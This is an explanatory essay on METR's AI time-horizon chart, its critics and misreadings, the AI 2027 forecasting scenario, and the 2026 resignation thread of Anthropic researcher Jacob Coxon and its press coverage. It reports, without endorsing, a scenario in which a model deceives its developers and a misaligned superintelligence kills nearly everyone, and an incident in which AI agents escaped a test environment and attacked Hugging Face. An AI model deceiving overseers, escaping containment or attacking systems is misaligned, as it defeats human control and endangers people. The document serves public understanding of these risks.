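The warnings of 2023 relied on arguments and on the reputations of the people who made them. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published a chart showing that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every few months. Every point on the chart is based on hundreds of recorded attempts, whereas a p(doom) isn't based on any measurement. But METR was measuring programming ability, and treating the chart as evidence of approaching catastrophe requires several further assumptions. The best-known attempt to supply them is AI 2027, a scenario that five writers released in April 2025, in which AI kills nearly everyone in one of the two endings.

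### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer. The first version had 170 tasks, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the total to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

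METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the chart. METR combines the times from successful attempts using a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid human timing for 29 percent of the current tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

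Next, each AI model attempts every task, usually six times, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Staff check the attempts for cheating. The time the AI takes doesn't count.

AI models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. METR fits α and β to each model's results, so that α reflects the model's general ability and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50 percent, p ÷ (1 − p) equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of α ÷ β.

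An imaginary model with α = 3 and β = 0.5 would have a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It would have a 73 percent chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 27 percent chance of completing one that takes a little over four hours. Its chance of success would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. As of March 2025, the doubling time was about seven months for models released since 2019. Later models improved faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about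 tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

These differences compound quickly. If the best model today has a horizon of one hour, this is where the best model would be two years from now:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | About 100 hours |

Eleven hours is about a day and a half of work, and 100 hours is two and a half working weeks. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6, a change of 12 days, adds more than 35 hours to the forecast.

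### How the chart spread

METR announced its results in a paper and on X, and other people on social media soon applied them to far more than software. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, pointed out that the paper, unlike the social media posts, made no claim about tasks in general. None of the tweets examined in the newsletter post mentioned that a result about programming might not hold for other kinds of thinking.

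The writer Nathan Witkin says in *Against the METR graph* that businesspeople, engineers and researchers kept reposting screenshots of METR's time-horizon chart. He quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* draws four lessons from the chart for policymakers, starting with how fast AI is improving.

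Nguyen and Fithian note that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt likened it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to climate change. Nguyen and Fithian presume that the chart convinced many people that AI investments would pay off, though they offer no evidence about investors. They also credit it with helping start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

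In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's time-horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". A month later, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) that when a measure becomes a meme, it "gains in popularity what it forfeits in ...".

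Thompson wrote in his 17 March column that METR had announced in February that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. He did not mention that this figure is for a 50 percent success rate. METR had also corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March, and the correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts the same model's horizon at 12 hours.

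The doubling time has also changed in retelling. MIT Technology Review returned to the chart in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of that article, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the chart had shown seven.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a person needs for the task, though many people think it means that an AI can work alone for two hours. An AI that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person, so it might work for only 20 or 30 minutes.

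A model cannot reliably do every task shorter than its horizon, although others assume it can. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's figures for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt at a failed task would therefore not necessarily succeed.

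Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model in Thompson's column, at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent. The horizon has grown at about the same rate at both levels. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR's original data gave doubling times of 212 days at 50 percent and 213 days at 80 percent.

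An 80 percent success rate isn't enough for many jobs either. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote in a list of the chart's limits that METR published in January 2026 that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If errors made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

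The most consequential misreading is to apply the chart to all kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, METR compares the AI with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing aims that no program can score.

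Readers also take the figures to be more exact than they are. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent better than the last. The estimates became less precise as models completed more of the longest tasks. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

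### Are the human times too long?

Witkin's essay is the harshest detailed criticism of the chart. His main target is HCAST, a task set that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, including most of those that take longer than a minute. METR timed these 97 tasks using 286 successful human attempts, about three per task. It recruited the people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so Witkin argues that most people could earn more by working slowly.

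He also found a comparison in METR's own paper between the people it hired and the engineers who maintained its software. The engineers solved some real problems from that software 5 to 18 times faster. On short tasks, the hired people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If a "five-hour" task would take a suitable expert one hour, an AI that completes it has replaced one hour of that expert's work.

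METR accepts that its task times are probably too long for people who know a project well. Whether this is an error depends on who the AI would replace. A firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer can use METR's figure, while a firm with an expert on its staff should use a much lower one. The argument about hourly pay is weaker because Witkin has no evidence that anyone slowed down.

Some corrections would make the horizons longer. METR ignores people who fail, although a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

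Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers during training and remembered them, which would make them look more capable than they are. He could check 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original study. Eleven of these consisted of tasks with published solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks whose solutions weren't published.

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's curve on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and their predictions were better on tasks they had held back. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time makes a task hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase and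 takes up the same space on the chart. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the models that followed it started in the easier range.

### Does the trend survive?

None of these errors would change the doubling time if they affected every task equally. If all the human completion times were five times too long, every horizon on the chart would fall to a fifth of its value, but the trend line would keep its slope. Even if the horizons were ten times too long, AI would reach any given horizon only 3.3 doublings later, which is about 23 months at the original pace or 13 months with doublings every four months.

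Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be equal. A specialist can't save much time on a task that takes anyone ten seconds, but might finish a ten-hour task in two hours. If METR overstated the human times for long tasks more than for short ones, the true trend line is flatter. METR's confidence intervals don't cover this possibility, because METR calculated them as if the human times were exact.

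Kwa thinks the effect on the long-run trend would be small, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. The arithmetic supports this view. That range is about 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really take a fifth of the stated time, the range shrinks to a factor of 2,000, or about 11 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months becomes about eight and a half months.

The recent acceleration is much more vulnerable to errors in estimated task lengths. Suppose that horizons appear to rise from 30 minutes to 16 hours in 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. If the 16-hour tasks actually take just over three hours, there were fewer than three doublings, about seven and a half months apart, and the acceleration disappears. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem, since most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings.

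ErnestScribbler's check is the best evidence so far that the trend is sound. It allowed for failed attempts, the small number of people per task and times estimated by experts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, it understated how long those tasks would take a typical engineer, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, since their criticism concerns what each point on the line means.

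Defenders add that METR found similar growth in other fields. In a comment on Transformer, which published an edited version of his essay, Witkin answers that those tests share the same faults. He says that many rely on guesses of how long people would take, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A steady trend on tidy tasks could be a poor guide to progress on real work. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", the ways real work tends to be harder than a test, such as changing surroundings or irreversible mistakes. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks that this should have been the main result, and that it would not have become a meme.

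The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a more direct comparison using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated the METR-style horizons of the companies' new models from their scores on an index of many benchmarks, then compared these estimates with the models' performance on internal research tasks. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the real-world horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The figures in AI 2027 were 111 and 114 times the real-world horizons. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's real figure. This implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

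Part of this gap may come from the choice of 80 percent as the success threshold. Suppose that a quarter of the tasks employees hand over can't be done at all, perhaps because the data are missing. Then no model could reach 80 percent at any task length. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his article. But OpenAI has also reported a gap. According to Newsroom America, it wrote in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original set. Newsroom America adds that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

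Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly than METR's chart or AI 2027 would predict. If that continues, the chart will become a worse guide to real research every month, but four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend.

METR had already begun to add messier work to its tests. On 20 November 2026, the day before Naam's article, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

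AI models are improving at this kind of work as well. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But those are judgments by a few experts, and METR can't turn them into hours or a doubling time, so there is still no trend to extrapolate for the skills that matter most to whether AI could take over AI research. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

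### From software tasks to extinction

AI 2027 extends the line anyway and describes what might happen beyond it. Its authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027. Vast numbers of AI copies speed up its research, and by the end of the year it has a superintelligence. Staff also find signs that one of their models has been deceiving them. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, it continues because China is close behind, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

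The first step in AI 2027 is AI outperforming the best human programmers, and one of the two published versions of the forecast for when this would happen extended METR's time horizons. But METR's chart provides no evidence about the later steps, which lead to an attack with biological weapons. Faster programming might not make research much faster if experiments still need scarce chips. The resulting superintelligence might not be misaligned, and a misaligned one might not kill people.

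Even the predicted date of automated programming depends heavily on how someone extends METR's trend line. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. All four fit the data equally well but produced very different forecasts.

AI 2027 treats superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, as likely. Kwa sees a good argument for this, because an AI that could do anything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But small changes in the assumptions then have huge effects. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. If each takes 5 percent less, it takes 80 months. Kwa notes that changing this one setting in the AI 2027 team's later model can move the forecast for the first automated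 programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that little data exists to show which setting is right.

The story made the forecast far more popular than a technical report would have been. Within weeks almost a million people had visited its website, and the team had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A YouTube video about the scenario later attracted millions of views. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, a reference to Kokotajlo. Vance's remark shows that he knew of the scenario, but not that he accepted its forecast.

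### The year in the title

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence, or even the end of humanity, would arrive in 2027. But in the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, the team's answer to whether they really thought things would move that fast was "sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and other team members' medians were later. They kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. They suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly.

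The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 18 percent in 2028 and 14 percent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. A reporter who compared the first date with the second would announce a two-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

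In early 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The team complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several outlets had compared the year it previously considered most likely with its new medians, and had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Inc also confused the arrival of very capable AI with the end of humanity, which comes three years later in the AI 2027 scenario and only in one of its endings.

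The team shares some of the blame. It admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, while the scenario's title included the year 2027. It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

### Later, then earlier again

The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved. These are the two authors' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

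| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median to a later date because of corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The two researchers raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

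The forecasts had begun to move earlier again by April 2026, partly because of METR's chart. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new data points and a faster doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgment that no chart could settle. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

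By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in the chart as a basis for forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies.

A different METR publication then moved their forecasts much further. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone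 was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4 percent chance.

Five days after METR's report, the AI 2027 forecasters all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Their post was subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although they had spent much of the year explaining that 2027 had never been a confident prediction.

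Naam's article appeared 11 days later and used other companies' data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The two findings are partly compatible, because an assistant that often fails can still save time for an expert who checks its work. Anthropic may also be further ahead than OpenAI or Google. But outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nguyen and Fithian were able to recalculate the time-horizon chart because its data are public, but the data behind the estimate that did most to bring the forecasts back to 2027 are not.

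## Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before METR published its assessment of the company, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. The posts included no chart or p(doom). Within a week the first post had 169 million views by X's count, about 28 times as many as a similar post by Jan Leike received when he left OpenAI in 2024.

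### Seven posts and a reply

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. In the first post, he wrote that his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not acting responsibly and were "gambling with our lives". He raised extinction in the third post, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who sound calm in the press admit their fear in private. Later in the thread, he said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

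Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it within hours. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

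Two more Anthropic researchers joined in. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asked what could possibly be similarly bad. AI Impacts had the same problem of defining what counts as similar when it added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to its survey question.

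Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with an essay calling for slower development. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day he complained to CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the two agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

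Coxon had limited knowledge of Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had worked there for four months. TechSpot (2026) dates his move from OpenAI to July, which would make it about two months. He also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force it to.

### From X to Westminster

Coxon, or someone helping him, had prepared the thread's launch. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, according to paddo, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. On 9 September PBS News Hour opened its broadcast with the story. Coxon also spoke to WIRED, Axios and CBS News. He told CBS that a super-advanced intelligence would be "smart enough to kill us", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

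The news also reached people who don't usually follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology. A friend on the arts beat asked the group what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". That had never happened to Forlini before.

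Within about two days of the post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already campaigning on the issue. Axios reported that Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was inviting senators to a briefing the following week, and paddo notes that he had begun drafting a bill to pause AI before Coxon posted. Cruz's remark is therefore better evidence than Sanders's campaign that the thread reached new people, though it didn't commit Cruz to any action.

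In Britain, Darren Jones, a former minister under Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's reply in a letter of 9 September asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham for a multinational treaty on AI. Jones also addressed the letter to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, and asked Burnham to put the subject on the agenda of the G7 and G20, according to a Sky News story on the website of the radio station Gaydio. A Labour MP separately proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

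### What 169 million views means

On 9 September, PBS News Hour reported that the post had more than 70 million views, and Axios reported more than 115 million. Forlini reported over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. A copy of the post in Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (2026), published on 12 September, shows 167 million. The count was 169 million on 13 September and still 169 million on 15 September, when Osterhout (2026) embedded the post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Almost nine-tenths of the views came in the first two days.

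X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and one person can add several views. Lichtenberg was therefore wrong to write that "over 100 million accounts" were showing that extinction had become an acceptable subject. The number of people who saw the post was almost certainly smaller than the number of views, and the count doesn't measure how many of them agreed with Coxon. The post had 791,000 likes on 15 September, or about one for every 214 views.

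The count also covers only the first post, in which Coxon accuses two companies of recklessness and never uses the word "extinction". People who saw only that post would have learned about the end-of-decade claim from someone else.

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's reach with that of two earlier resignation posts:

| Who left | Views | What the post warned about |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
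| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | "The world is in peril" |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 150 million in two days, 169 million in a week | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes is a complaint about one company's priorities. Sharma's letter was even less like Coxon's. It referred to the poets Rilke and William Stafford and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). Coxon's message was the simplest of the three, which may be one reason it spread further.

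However, the totals don't suggest that Coxon's wording made people unusually likely to share the post. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's had 164,000, or one for every 1,030. Most of Sharma's readers were probably already interested in AI, and such people repost more readily than a general audience. Coxon's rate may also have been much higher in the first few hours.

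### How "more than 10%" travelled

Hubinger's estimate came with details that are hard to fit into one headline. It was his own minimum estimate for a ten-year period. He also explained on X that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising when AI builds smarter versions of itself.

Some outlets kept most of the estimate. The Fox Business headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), also gave the ten-year limit. CBS News left the limit out of its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), but gave it in the first sentence. A user called lamplighter (2026) copied the headline and that sentence to the discussion site Drudge Retort.

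The local news site SFist changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). This turned a minimum, which could mean 11 or 60 percent, into a best guess. SFist also wrote that the estimate applied "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from Hubinger's reply. A reader might conclude that ordinary precautions would remove the danger, although Hubinger had just written that his company had no plan for it.

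Other writers mixed up the two men. HotHardware's headline was *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026). Coxon quit, but the year comes from Hubinger's ten-year estimate, and the headline omits the probability. Briefly's *Shut It Down* made the opposite mistake and called Hubinger a former employee, when the most newsworthy fact about his reply was that he still worked at Anthropic.

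The two time frames were also easy to confuse. In September 2026, "the end of the decade" was a little over three years away, or four if the decade includes 2030. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026), put words in quotation marks that Coxon hadn't written and lengthened his time frame by several years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) made the opposite error. It opened by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although it later quoted Hubinger's longer time frame. Paddo's summary also put Hubinger's 10 percent in "this decade".

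The change matters for the number. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent risk over ten years would mean this much risk by the end of 2029, 3.3 years after the post:

1 − 0.9^(3.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 percent. Hubinger probably doesn't think the danger is constant, since he is worried about systems that don't exist yet, but he gave no figure for the shorter period. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was one of the few reports to point out that his forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

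His remark that present models pose a low risk appeared in the text of several reports, including those by Sky News and the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026), but not in any of these headlines.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, compared Hubinger's number with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median answer to the question about losing control was also 10 percent. Hubinger's claim was considerably stronger, because the survey question had no time limit and included disempowerment as well as extinction, while he gave at least the same probability to a worse outcome within ten years.

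### Why this post?

A few modest advantages could be enough to produce a 28-fold difference in reach, because they compound with each round of sharing. Suppose every 100 people who see one post lead another 120 to see it, while every 100 who see a second post lead another 150. By the fifteenth round, the second post is gaining 1.25¹⁵, or about 28, times as many new viewers as the first.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger over data centres. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone tracked opposition to them. Polls found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left, and by the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to restrict them. A public already angry with AI companies might well be more receptive to an insider's accusation. But Coxon never mentioned data centres, and worry about higher electricity bills is very different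 from fear of extinction.

Forlini and her editor, Jeremy Kahn, point to recent incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. Coxon's thread also came in a week full of AI news. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay urging "extreme caution", and on the day of the thread OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough.

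Paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When earlier researchers resigned, their companies stayed silent, but this time senior colleagues agreed in public. Paddo endorses the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term for this, "preference cascade", which means that people voice a belief they already held once they see others do so. But Hubinger may have replied because the thread was already spreading. Paddo also counts Pachocki among those who answered Coxon, although Pachocki's essay came before Coxon's post.

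An open letter from July 2026 is a problem for all three explanations. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Pachocki and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Opinion had already turned against data centres, the Hugging Face attack had already happened, and the signatories were far more numerous and senior than the insiders who backed Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg lists the letter among the warnings that had less effect. "Deliberately pacing" is much duller than "kill all humans", so the wording probably mattered more than paddo allows.

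Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible. He adds that Coxon's reach therefore doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's. A cascade can explain why attention kept growing, but not why it began with this post. Lichtenberg attributes that partly to chance, such as the timing of X's algorithm or which accounts happened to share the post first. The newspaper exclusive and the quick shares by policy accounts suggest that planning also helped start it.

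X has data that could distinguish between some of these explanations. If Hubinger's reply was decisive, hourly views should have jumped soon after it. If anger over data centres was decisive, the post should have spread fastest among users who had already complained about them, and other attacks on AI companies that summer should also have done unusually well. An experiment could test for a cascade by showing groups of people the same post with different view counts and asking how plausible they find it.

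By 17 September, two Google DeepMind researchers had followed Coxon in quitting with a similar warning. The public mood and the recent incidents were the same, so if the researchers' announcements reached only a few million people, novelty or luck probably explains much of Coxon's success.

### A warning without receipts

Several journalists objected that Coxon had offered no evidence. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle because he had revealed nothing secret about either company. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted emails, screenshots or a proposal that regulators could act on. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wondered how Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job".

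These complaints are fair when applied to "neither company is acting responsibly", an accusation that needs examples. They are less fair to the rest of the thread. Coxon did suggest a remedy, the temporary ban, and no screenshot could prove what a future superintelligence would do. His claim about his colleagues' beliefs could be checked, and three of them backed him. But they all worked for the same company and may have influenced each other's opinions, so their agreement is much better evidence that the fear is sincere than that it is justified.

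Other critics saw a panic. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed the atmosphere inside AI companies. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, recalled a student prank in which he and his friends ran into a crowded computer room shouting that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and the pranksters couldn't calm them down. The story shows how hard it is to take back an alarm. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Hubinger seem to believe what they wrote.

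### "Doom trolling"

In June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport attacked such warnings in a New York Times op-ed, which he summarized on his blog. He accused AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He thought Anthropic had done much the same in a report about AI that improves itself.

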